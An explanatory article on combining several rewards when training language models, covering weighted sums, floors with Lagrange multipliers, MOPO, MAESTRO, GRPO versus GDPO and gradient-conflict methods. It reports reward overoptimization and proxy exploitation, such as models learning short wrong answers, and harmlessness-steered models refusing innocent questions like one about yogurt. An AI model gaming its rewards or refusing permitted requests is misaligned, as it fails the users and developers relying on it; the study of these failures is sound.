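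Cross and colleagues proved that the result can be worse than these linear scores suggest. If the possible attribute combinations are bounded, every point on the Pareto front, including the one people like least, is the unique maximum of some V that rises with every attribute. On the curved limit, one such function is b + a³/1000. It rises with a but is highest at (0, 10), where people get 10 out of a possible 22.4.

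The paper's example is a restaurant agent whose objectives are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. A scoring function can increase with both and still lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

Such an agent still ends on the Pareto front, so it can reach the worst possible state only if that state lies on the front, which requires an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues also point out that they proved only that harmful functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which functions training tends to produce, and their model has none. The function b + a³/1000 is contrived, since it makes the first point of a worth a thousandth of a point of b. But a + 2b is an ordinary mistake in the weights, and it does just as much damage on a straight limit.

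### Judging a system by its weakest objective

A worst-case score, also called a Chebyshev score, can select the balanced model. The designers choose a target z for each objective, usually the best result that any available system achieves, and calculate the largest weighted shortfall:

D = max( w₁(z₁ − r₁), …, w_K(z_K − r_K) )

This method selects the system with the lowest D. With targets of 0.9 and both weights equal to 1, the three models' largest shortfalls are 0.8, 0.45 and 0.8, so it selects the balanced model. If the targets are slightly above the best results available, every point on the Pareto front, including points in a dent, has or ties for the lowest D under some choice of weights.

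This rule suits designers who would find one very bad result unacceptable whatever the others were. But it ignores everything except the largest shortfall. A model that scores (0.46, 0.46) beats one that scores (0.45, 0.85), although most people would give up 0.01 on the first objective to gain 0.39 on the second. Two models that tie on their worst objective get the same score, so designers often add a small multiple of the ordinary sum to break ties.

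An unrealistic target can also do harm. Suppose the target for honesty is 0.9 but no available system scores above 0.2. The honesty shortfall is then at least 0.7, and accuracy can fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without making the score worse.

### Floors and Lagrange multipliers

Designers may know how much honesty they need without knowing how much of it they would trade for a point of accuracy. In that case, they can maximise one objective and set a floor for each of the others. On the curved limit, maximising a with a floor of 6 on b gives (8, 6).

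A floor also limits the damage from wrong exchange rates. Suppose people value 2a + b and the designers require a ≥ 6. On the curved limit, every point left on the front is worth at least 20 to people, compared with 10 for the worst point without the floor.

Training needs a single score, so developers usually enforce a floor with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the constrained objective. For the floor b ≥ 6, the score is

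L = a + λ(b − 6)

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. The training program alternates between improving the system under the current score and updating the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(6 − b))

where η is a step size. If b is below the floor, λ rises and b counts for more. If b is above it, λ falls. With η = 0.1 and a system that reaches the best point each time, the first rounds on the curved limit are:

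| Round | λ | Best point (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| 2 | 0.60 | (8.6, 5.1) |
| 3 | 0.69 | (8.2, 5.7) |
| 4 | 0.72 | (8.1, 5.8) |
| In the limit | 0.75 | (8, 6) |

The final score, a + 0.75b, is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of about 0.57 and 0.43. Training found the weight that achieves the level the designers chose.

The method can also be combined with fixed weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses the score Σ wₖRₖ + Σ λⱼRⱼ, where the first sum covers the objectives that may be traded off freely and the second covers those with floors.

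Because the score is a weighted sum at every moment, it can miss the same solutions as any other weighted sum. On the straight limit with the floor b ≥ 6, the right answer is (4, 6), but the score is highest at (10, 0) when λ is below 1 and at (0, 10) when λ is above 1. The multiplier keeps crossing 1, so the system swings between these extremes. In the example with the dent, the balanced model has the highest first score among those with a second score of at least 0.4, but no multiplier gives it the highest weighted sum.

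Agnihotri's dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), notes that Lagrangian and penalty methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints only weakly. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the methods' theoretical guarantees hold only for an average over the policies produced during training. On the straight limit, for example, spending 40% of the rounds at (10, 0) and 60% at (0, 10) averages (4, 6), but the developer has to release one model, and none of those rounds produced a model at (4, 6).

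Adding a KL penalty reduces the swings. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

start(y) · exp( (r₀(y) + λr₁(y)) / β )

where r₀ is the reward being maximised and r₁ is the one with a floor. Probabilities now shift gradually as λ rises. A formula in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) implies that the average of r₁ rises at a rate equal to its variance among the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If all the answers that the model might give to a question are equally honest, no multiplier can make the model more honest on that question.

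*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the system violates the constraint. For the floor b ≥ 6, the score would be a − P·max(0, 6 − b). With P = 5, the score along the straight limit is 4 at (4, 6), −20 at (10, 0) and 0 at (0, 10), so it is highest at the right point. For the three models with a floor of 0.4, the scores are −0.6, 0.45 and 0.1, and the balanced model has the highest. But the penalty has to be large enough. With P = 1, the first model scores highest, at 0.6, despite breaking the floor.

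Designers also have to choose the level of the floor, and they can set it too high or too low. If they require b ≥ 12 on the curved limit, no point qualifies, and the multiplier rises without end while a falls towards zero. If they set the floor too low, the system can lose everything above it. With a floor of 6, a system that starts with b = 9 can drop to 6 without breaking the rule.

### Floors in the training of language models

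In Safe RLHF, developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes the training objective as maximising the average helpfulness reward minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average harm score at or below a threshold τ. Like an average KL divergence, an average harm score can hide rare but severe failures. If τ is 0.1, a model that scores 0 for harm on 99 prompts and 10 on the hundredth still meets the constraint.

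Later methods try to make the constraint stricter. HC-RLHF replaces the requirement on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* includes an experiment that reverses the usual roles, maximising safety with a floor under helpfulness. The floor was −0.6473 on the scale of a learned reward model, and the starting model scored −0.8867. After training on about 74,000 prompts, helpfulness was −0.6479, just below the floor, and safety had risen from −1.8997 to −1.6034. On about 7,000 test prompts, the trained model met the floor. Both scores improved, so the starting model had been inside the Pareto front and could be made safer without losing helpfulness.

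*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces MOPO, a method that applies floors directly to human comparisons between pairs of answers. The designers choose a primary objective, and MOPO maximises how often people would prefer the new model's answers on that objective. For each secondary objective, the corresponding rate has to stay above a floor.

MOPO accounts for errors in rates estimated from limited data. These errors matter more for a floor than for the primary objective, where it is enough to rank the answers correctly, because an estimate slightly above the true rate makes a model that fails the floor look acceptable. MOPO therefore finds a small reweighting of the data that makes the secondary objective look as bad as possible, and requires even that pessimistic estimate to stay above the floor.

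Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on a model with seven billion parameters, using three reward models to judge its answers. They compared it with training on each reward alone and with several other methods, including PARM, which needs the user to supply weights:

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour reward only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
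| Harmlessness reward only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on a single reward raised that reward the most but made the other two negative. MOPO kept all three positive, but achieved about half the helpfulness of training on helpfulness alone. PARM was more harmless than MOPO, so MOPO was not better on every objective.

Another test required the average answer length to stay within a set range, and it did in every case. Again, single answers could still be too long or too short.

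MOPO's floors change during training. Agnihotri and colleagues note that designers seldom know the right thresholds, so their program resets each floor at regular intervals to a fraction of what the model recently achieved. This prevents sudden losses, but performance on an objective may still decline slowly. If the fraction were 0.9 and the model fell to its floor every time, ten resets would leave about 35% of the original level. The paper does not report such a decline, and its results changed little when the researchers varied the fraction. Still, a developer who needs a firm minimum should fix it in advance.

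### Limits on how far a reward may rise

Because of Goodhart's law, some rewards need an upper limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for such limits in composite rewards, which combine several reward models. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the words matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

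In one experiment with two rewards, training on either reward alone raised the overall quality score up to a turning point, called a proxy point, and then lowered it. A surface fitted to the quality scores for both rewards together did not peak at the two separate proxy points, because the rewards were correlated. Developers who find a safe level for each reward separately may therefore choose the wrong combination.

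Moskovitz and colleagues then used Lagrange multipliers to bring each reward to its proxy point. In one version, the proxy points are floors, and training keeps the model as close as possible to where it started while meeting them. Once a reward reaches its floor, its multiplier can drop to zero, but training on the other reward may still raise it past the proxy point. Another version requires each reward to equal its proxy point, so a multiplier can become negative and lower a reward that is too high.

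In the reported experiment, the constrained methods improved the quality score, but that score was an average of other automatic measures, so the experiment does not show that people would have preferred the replies. The method also needs a trustworthy measure of quality to locate the proxy points, but designers use proxies because they lack one that is easy to obtain.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the approach with a reward model based on a language model. The researchers searched for the proxy point several times and kept the most cautious result. They also found that the original formula for keeping multipliers between −1 and 1 made the multipliers react too slowly, so a multiplier stayed high long after the system had met its constraint. They replaced the formula with a simple cutoff at −1 and 1.

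### Strict priority

With a strict priority order, designers compare systems on the most important objective first and use the second only to break ties. This works well when the first objective is a yes-or-no requirement, such as never revealing a customer's password. Many systems will pass, and designers can then use the lower objectives to choose among them.

A strict priority order works badly when the first objective has a continuous score, because exact ties almost never happen. A system with 90.1% accuracy ranks above one with 90.0%, even if the second is far more honest. On the curved limit, ranking a above b gives (10, 0), although reducing a by only 0.1 would let b rise from 0 to 1.4. Near that end of the curve, each small gain in a requires a much larger loss in b.

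Treating small differences as ties is one remedy, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose three systems score (0.90, 0.1), (0.86, 0.5) and (0.82, 0.9), and differences of up to 0.05 on the first objective count as ties. The second system beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Accepting only systems within a fixed margin of the best available score on the first objective, then choosing the one that scores highest on the second, avoids the cycle. This is equivalent to setting a floor on the first objective and maximising the second.

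The choice of rule matters even for a handful of candidates. Here are the four versions of the appliance assistant again, with a brevity score in place of length, set at 1 for an empty answer and 0 for one of 200 words:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Brevity | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Different rules select three different winners:

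| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | B |
| Weighted sum with 0.5 on accuracy, 0.4 on brevity and 0.1 on honesty | C |
| Worst-case score with all targets at 1 and equal weights | B |
| Highest accuracy with honesty of at least 0.7 | A |
| Highest accuracy with honesty of at least 0.7 and brevity of at least 0.5 | B |
| Honesty first, then accuracy | A |
| Brevity first | C |

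D never wins because B dominates it. A, B and C are all defensible choices, and someone who wanted to release C, the bluffing assistant, could choose weights that make it win.

### Averaging separately trained models

Designers can also avoid choosing the weights before training. The simplest way is to train a separate model for every set of weights a user might want, but each additional set takes more computing time. Lee and colleagues tested eleven combinations of harmlessness and helpfulness, and training a model for each took about 102 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

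Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, needs only one model per objective. Developers train each model on a single reward and then average their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_K·θ_K

θₖ is the list of parameters of the model trained on objective k, and w is the preferred mix. For 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, every parameter of the new model is 0.7 times its value in the helpful model plus 0.3 times its value in the harmless one. All the models need the same architecture and the same starting point, so that each parameter plays a comparable role in all of them. Changing the mix later only requires averaging the parameters again. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, training took 18.5 hours.

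The method assumes that averaging the parameters of two models produces a model that behaves roughly halfway between them, or better. Training does not enforce this, because no reward scores the averaged models. If the models being averaged resemble the single-reward models in the MOPO experiment, each has also lost a lot of performance on the objectives it was not trained on.

Bone Soups, a successor to rewarded soups, trains each model on an unequal mixture of the rewards instead of on a single reward. It did better than rewarded soups in most of the tests by Lee and colleagues, but it was sensitive to the mixture. The front collapsed at a setting of 0.6, which they say the original paper recommended.

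### Steering one model with a stated preference

In a method called MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues train a single model that takes the weights as an instruction. Each prompt begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and during reinforcement learning the answer's reward is the sum of its scores on the objectives, weighted by those percentages. After training, a user can change the balance by changing the percentages.

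In one test prompt, the user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists animals. With equal weights, it also advises the user to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

The training program has to select which preferences to train the model on. Earlier methods drew them from a fixed distribution, and Lee and colleagues show that the choice of distribution can determine whether the model learns to follow preferences at all. They compared three distributions: one that favours balanced weights, one that favours weights near the extremes, and one that treats all weights alike. The distribution that favours balance gave the best results for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness it gave the worst, and the front collapsed: the model gave much the same balance whatever the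 user requested. A developer cannot tell in advance which of these results to expect.

An average over preferences can hide this. Suppose 10% of the sampled preferences are hard to satisfy. One model scores 0.9 on the easy preferences and 0.4 on the hard ones, and another scores 0.8 and 0.5. The first has the higher average, 0.85 against 0.77, so training on the average favours it even though it is worse for users with hard preferences. Lee and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the hard preferences make up less than half of the sample and the gains and losses are of equal size.

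MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training. At each step, it samples some preferences, measures how well the model satisfies them, and shifts the distribution towards those with the lowest scores. It then updates the model on preferences from the new distribution. This applies the worst-case idea to users' preferences, but each preference's score is still a weighted sum.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO, Bone Soups and rewarded soups at eleven weightings of harmlessness against helpfulness, using prompts that often invite harmful answers. MAESTRO's lowest weighted score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.29 for rewarded soups. MAESTRO stayed ahead when they scored the same answers with reward models that no method had trained on, so it is less likely to have merely exploited the original reward models. It also took only nine hours to train.

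A narrow front can mean that the objectives conflict very little, rather than that training has failed. On a summarising task, two reward models, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the original text, ranked pairs of summaries almost independently, agreeing on about 44% of pairs where chance would give 50%. The harmlessness and helpfulness models agreed on only 26%. With the summarising rewards, MAESTRO gave nearly the same answer for every preference, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

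Steering also reproduces any faults in the rewards. On another set of prompts, models told to favour harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalised these refusals, but the reward model used in training scored them highly, so the models were following the stated preference as measured by a faulty proxy. MAESTRO trains on weighted sums, so its guarantees cover only supported points, and no choice of percentages is guaranteed to produce a compromise that lies in a dent.

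Agnihotri and colleagues doubt that users can state their preferences as numerical weights, and ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean in practice. In Xu and colleagues' method, users don't have to state them, because a small additional network predicts the weights from each prompt. The network is trained partly on the rewards that the model's own answers receive, and an objective with a higher reward gets a larger target weight. In the simplest setting, rewards of 2 and 0 give target weights of 0.88 and 0.12. These targets reflect the balance that an answer achieved, which may not be the balance that the user needed. If the model's answers to some kind of question are already weak on honesty, this part of the training signal lowers the weight on honesty for those questions.

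Users who set the weights can set one to zero. That is reasonable for humour, but a developer may not want users to switch off harmlessness when other people could be hurt. The score that combines weights with multipliers allows a compromise, where users choose the weights on objectives that affect only them and the developer sets floors for the rest.

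## Training on several rewards: why the easier one wins

A developer can choose a sound scoring rule and still not get the system that would score highest under it, because training depends on score differences among the answers the model currently writes. If the rule rewards both correctness and brevity, the model may become brief long before it becomes correct, and it can become less correct in the meantime.

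### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. It follows the procedure described earlier, in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt and the training program compares their scores, but it adds a step. The program divides each response's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so a response with score r gets

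advantage = (r − mean) / std

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response is assigned the response's advantage. The program also limits each step. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, changing it further in the same direction no longer improves the score the program is maximising.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but it also makes rare results count for more. If one of four responses is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. If three are correct, they get +0.5 each and the wrong one gets −1.5.

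### Adding the rewards first

DeepSeek designed GRPO for a single reward. Developers with several rewards usually give GRPO their weighted sum. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the developers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model from 2025, added a weighted length reward in this way.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that adding the rewards before computing advantages discards information. Take a group of two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, say correctness and brevity. If the first response meets neither and the second meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response instead meets both, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, but the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. Training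 therefore pushes the model equally hard towards a response that meets one objective and a response that meets both.

Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward before adding:

A = w₁·(r₁ − mean₁)/std₁ + … + w_K·(r_K − mean_K)/std_K

The program then rescales the results across all the prompts in the batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge. For the group of two, with equal weights and before the batch step, the advantages are:

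| Total rewards | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO has a related weakness when one reward varies much more than the others. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. In their example with three rewards, one reward accounts for 91% of that sum, so it largely determines the size of the group's update.

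The total reward can also vary too little within a group. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that rewards which move in opposite directions can push the total's standard deviation towards zero, which turns noise into large advantages. Suppose one response scores 0.90 and 0.10 on two rewards, and another scores 0.11 and 0.90. Their totals are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 1.01, but GRPO still assigns them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, while GDPO gives both zero.

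It is less clear that GRPO is wrong to treat different mixes of rewards alike. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO treats two responses with the same weighted total identically, even if their individual rewards differ. But designers who choose a weighted sum have decided that such responses are equally good. GDPO in effect replaces the designers' weights with ones that change from prompt to prompt, depending on how much each reward varies.

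The new weights may not be the ones the designers want. For example, suppose one of four responses is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is both correct and short. GRPO gives −0.5 to each of the first three and +1.5 to the last. GDPO also gives the last the highest value, +1.37, but it gives −0.63 to the correct, long response and only −0.37 to each of the wrong, short ones. The long response gets a large penalty because the other three are short. GDPO can also magnify noise. If honesty scores range only from 0.50 to 0.54, GDPO scales up the differences until they count as much as any other reward, even if they are mostly errors by the scorer.

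### When every response fails

Normalising each reward separately does not help when every response in the group gets the same score on a reward. Every deviation from the mean is then zero, so neither algorithm learns anything from that reward, whether all the responses failed or all succeeded.

Training that compares responses to the same problem favours easy objectives. Suppose the model solves a type of problem 1% of the time and the developers sample 16 responses per problem. The chance that all 16 are wrong is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, so correctness affects the update in only about 15% of groups. If half the responses are short enough, nearly every group contains both short and long ones, so brevity affects nearly every update.

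When every response in a group is wrong, only the brevity reward can differ between them, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. Lowering the weight on brevity does not weaken this incentive in GRPO, which applies the weight before normalising within the group. At a weight of 0.5, a long wrong response and a short one have total rewards of 0 and 0.5, but their advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71. GDPO applies the weight after normalising within the group, so the weight does have an effect.

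Drawing more responses per group helps somewhat. With 64 instead of 16, correctness would affect about 47% of groups, but the model would have to generate four times as many responses. Another remedy is to reward progress towards the hard objective. Hu, Jing and colleagues trained models to write programs using a chain of rewards: for valid syntax, for compiling, for running without errors, and for passing every test, which had the largest weight, 0.60. The model can then learn to write programs that run even from a group in which no program passes every test.

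### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first compared the algorithms on tool calling, where a model has to request a program, such as a search function, by name and with the right inputs. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and repeated each training run five times. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

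They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a variant that other developers had adopted for different reasons. It does tell the earlier cases apart, since totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ∓0.5 and totals of 0 and 2 give ∓1. On a standard test of tool calling, the smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored as follows:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
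| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The variant learned to call tools about as accurately as ordinary GRPO but lost the required format entirely, probably because the two rewards have different ranges. Without the division, two responses that differ only in format get advantages of ±0.5, while two at opposite ends of the correctness scale get ±3. With the division, both pairs get ±0.71, so format has more influence. Part of GDPO's lead may likewise come from putting the two rewards on the same scale. The lead was smaller for the larger, three-billion-parameter model, at 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

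### Mathematics under a length limit

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer and one point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. These rewards compete because reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and hard problems often need a lot of it. The team trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems for 500 steps, with 16 responses per problem.

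Under both algorithms, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps.

The cost was clearest on AIME, a demanding American school competition:

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
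|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every case, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME after training than before. On easier tests, accuracy mostly stayed about the same or rose.

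Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length for the 7B model, while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

The average rewards for short and long responses suggest why. Let p_short and p_long be the chances that a short and a long response to a problem are correct. With a length weight of w, a short response earns p_short + w on average and a long one earns p_long. A long response therefore earns more only if its chance of being correct is higher by more than w. This is impossible at w = 1. At w = 0.5, the difference must exceed 50 percentage points, which is probably true of few problems. At w = 0.25, it must exceed only 25.

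### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

Liu and colleagues then changed the reward itself to a conditional one, in which the model got the length point only if its answer was also correct. With w = 1, a short response now earns 2·p_short on average, so a long response earns more only if it is more than twice as likely to be correct. On a hard problem where a short response is correct 10% of the time and a long one 25%, the averages are 0.20 and 0.25, so the long response earns more. On an easy problem where the chances are 80% and 90%, the averages are 1.6 and 0.9, and the short response earns more.

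The results for the 7B model trained with GDPO fit this pattern, with the largest changes on the hardest test:

| Test | Accuracy, plain → conditional | Over 4,000 tokens, plain → conditional |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 53.1% → 57.7% | 0.2% → 12.3% |
| Olympiad problems | 59.7% → 60.8% | 0.4% → 6.2% |
| AMC | 84.0% → 85.9% | 0.3% → 3.8% |
| Minerva | 53.8% → 53.4% | 0.1% → 1.0% |
| MATH | 93.9% → 93.9% | 0.1% → 1.4% |

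The conditional length reward gave up some brevity for accuracy compared with the plain one. It still improved both over the untrained model, which scored 55.4% on AIME and ran over the limit 85.6% of the time. The accuracy lost under the plain reward was therefore avoidable. GRPO gained less from the same change. Its AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but its share of overlong responses jumped from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weight on length also became useful again, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

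With conditional rewards, if every response in a group is wrong, both rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group, which is still better than learning to give short wrong answers.

Conditional rewards also suit some objectives much better than others. Brevity has little value in a wrong answer, so rewarding it only in correct answers loses nothing. But when the appliance assistant admits that it doesn't know something, it has not given the correct answer, so an honesty reward conditional on correctness would never reinforce the admission.

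In a last experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model to write programs, with one reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward given only when the program passed all of them. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, GDPO cut the share of faulty programs on one set of contest problems from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the pass rate barely moved, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On another set, faults fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also dropped, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

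### GDPO in other hands

Other developers soon took up GDPO, for example to train a model that runs several searches in parallel in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). But later comparisons have found smaller gains than NVIDIA did. Hu, Jing and colleagues trained programming models of four sizes on seven rewards, and measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four tests:

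| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO led clearly only at the largest size. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, adds the rewards first, as GRPO does, then divides by a number that depends on how closely the rewards are correlated, not on how widely each varies. It did best at every size, which suggests that normalising each reward separately is not the only way to handle unequal scales, and perhaps not the best.

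*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, includes logs of four GDPO runs and describes the method as an idea that failed. GDPO can weaken the influence of correctness. If a program normalises five unrelated rewards and adds them with equal weights, correctness supplies only about a fifth of the variation in the total. When a model exploits a combination of rewards, Verma advises making the reward depend on correctness, which is similar to the remedy that worked in NVIDIA's mathematics experiment. These were small-scale runs by one person, so they are weak evidence against GDPO in general.

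Some researchers adjust the weights during training instead. In *DRBO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measure performance on each objective and raise the weight on the weakest one. They report more balanced results in writing answers with citations and in conversations about online shopping.

### Conflicting gradients

GRPO and GDPO both combine the rewards into one advantage per response before computing how to change the model. Another approach is to compute a separate change for each reward and then combine the changes. The gradient of a reward is the direction of parameter change that would raise it fastest. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, which means a small step along one lowers the other reward.

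In a model with only two parameters, the gradient might be (4, 0) for brevity and (−1, 1) for correctness. We can estimate how an update affects a reward by multiplying the update by that reward's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results. An update equal to the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5), changes brevity by 4 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 6 and correctness by −1 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −1. Correctness falls even though the two rewards have the same weight, because its gradient is only about a third as long.

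*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) sets out the three standard methods for avoiding this.

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) steps along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, the weights are 3/13 for brevity and 10/13 for correctness. Unless the shortest average is zero, the step improves every objective.

Projecting Conflicting Gradients (PCGrad) removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The brevity gradient becomes (2, 2), which no longer affects correctness, and the correctness gradient becomes (0, 1), which no longer affects brevity. The program then averages the two.

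Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent (CAGrad) starts from the ordinary average and looks nearby for the update whose worst effect on any objective is as good as possible. A constant c limits how far it may look, as a fraction of the average's length. With c = 0.5, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Update | Effect on brevity | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | −1 |
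| PCGrad | (1, 1.5) | +4 | +0.5 |
| CAGrad | (0.94, 1.06) | +3.8 | +0.1 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | +0.6 | +0.6 |

All three methods turn the loss of correctness into a gain, at the price of slower progress on brevity.

MGDA and PCGrad can also stop too soon. If the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions, both methods produce an update of zero. No small step can improve both objectives there, so the model has reached a compromise, but not necessarily the one the designers wanted. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to MGDA.

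Their method, RACO, applies CAGrad to language models and takes the designers' weights into account. It trains directly on pairs of answers, with a preferred answer marked for each objective, so it needs no reward model. Like CAGrad, RACO starts from the weighted average of the gradients and adds a correction, which is itself a mixture of the gradients. Chen and colleagues found that the correction often gave most of its weight to the objective the designers cared about least, so they capped each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the designers had assigned it. If the designers' weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction would use 0.3 and 0.7, RACO uses 0.3 and 0.2 instead, which lowers the minor objective's share of the correction from 70% to 40%.

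Chen and colleagues tested RACO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. People had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. They preferred the longer summary in 60% of the roughly 93,000 pairs. The researchers compared RACO with a weighted sum and with AMoPO, an earlier method, by measuring how strongly each model favoured the right summary in pairs it had not trained on. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved the quality scores of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but only RACO also improved its conciseness scores. RACO had the best trade-offs across five sets of weights on both models tested.

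The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were more mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged pairs of answers, with instructions to put harmlessness first. When training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the rival method. When helpfulness had less weight, RACO won less than half the time in several comparisons, and 43% of the time in the worst. Chen and colleagues explain that in some of these settings the rival methods were slightly more harmless but far less helpful.

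RACO's convergence theorem also shows a limit to what the method can achieve. If training settles anywhere, it settles at a point where ordinary training on the weighted sum could also have stopped. Any lasting advantage must come from reaching a better one of these points, or from reaching it sooner.

### Do these methods beat a weighted sum?

Researchers had already disputed this for other kinds of model. In 2022, two studies concluded that the special methods gained little or nothing.

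*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods with a plain, unweighted sum on image recognition and simulated robot control. With standard techniques added to stabilise training and prevent overfitting, no method consistently beat the sum. The sum was also much faster, since most of the other methods need a separate gradient for every objective. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum when recognising 40 attributes of faces. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while PCGrad and MGDA took more than a week.

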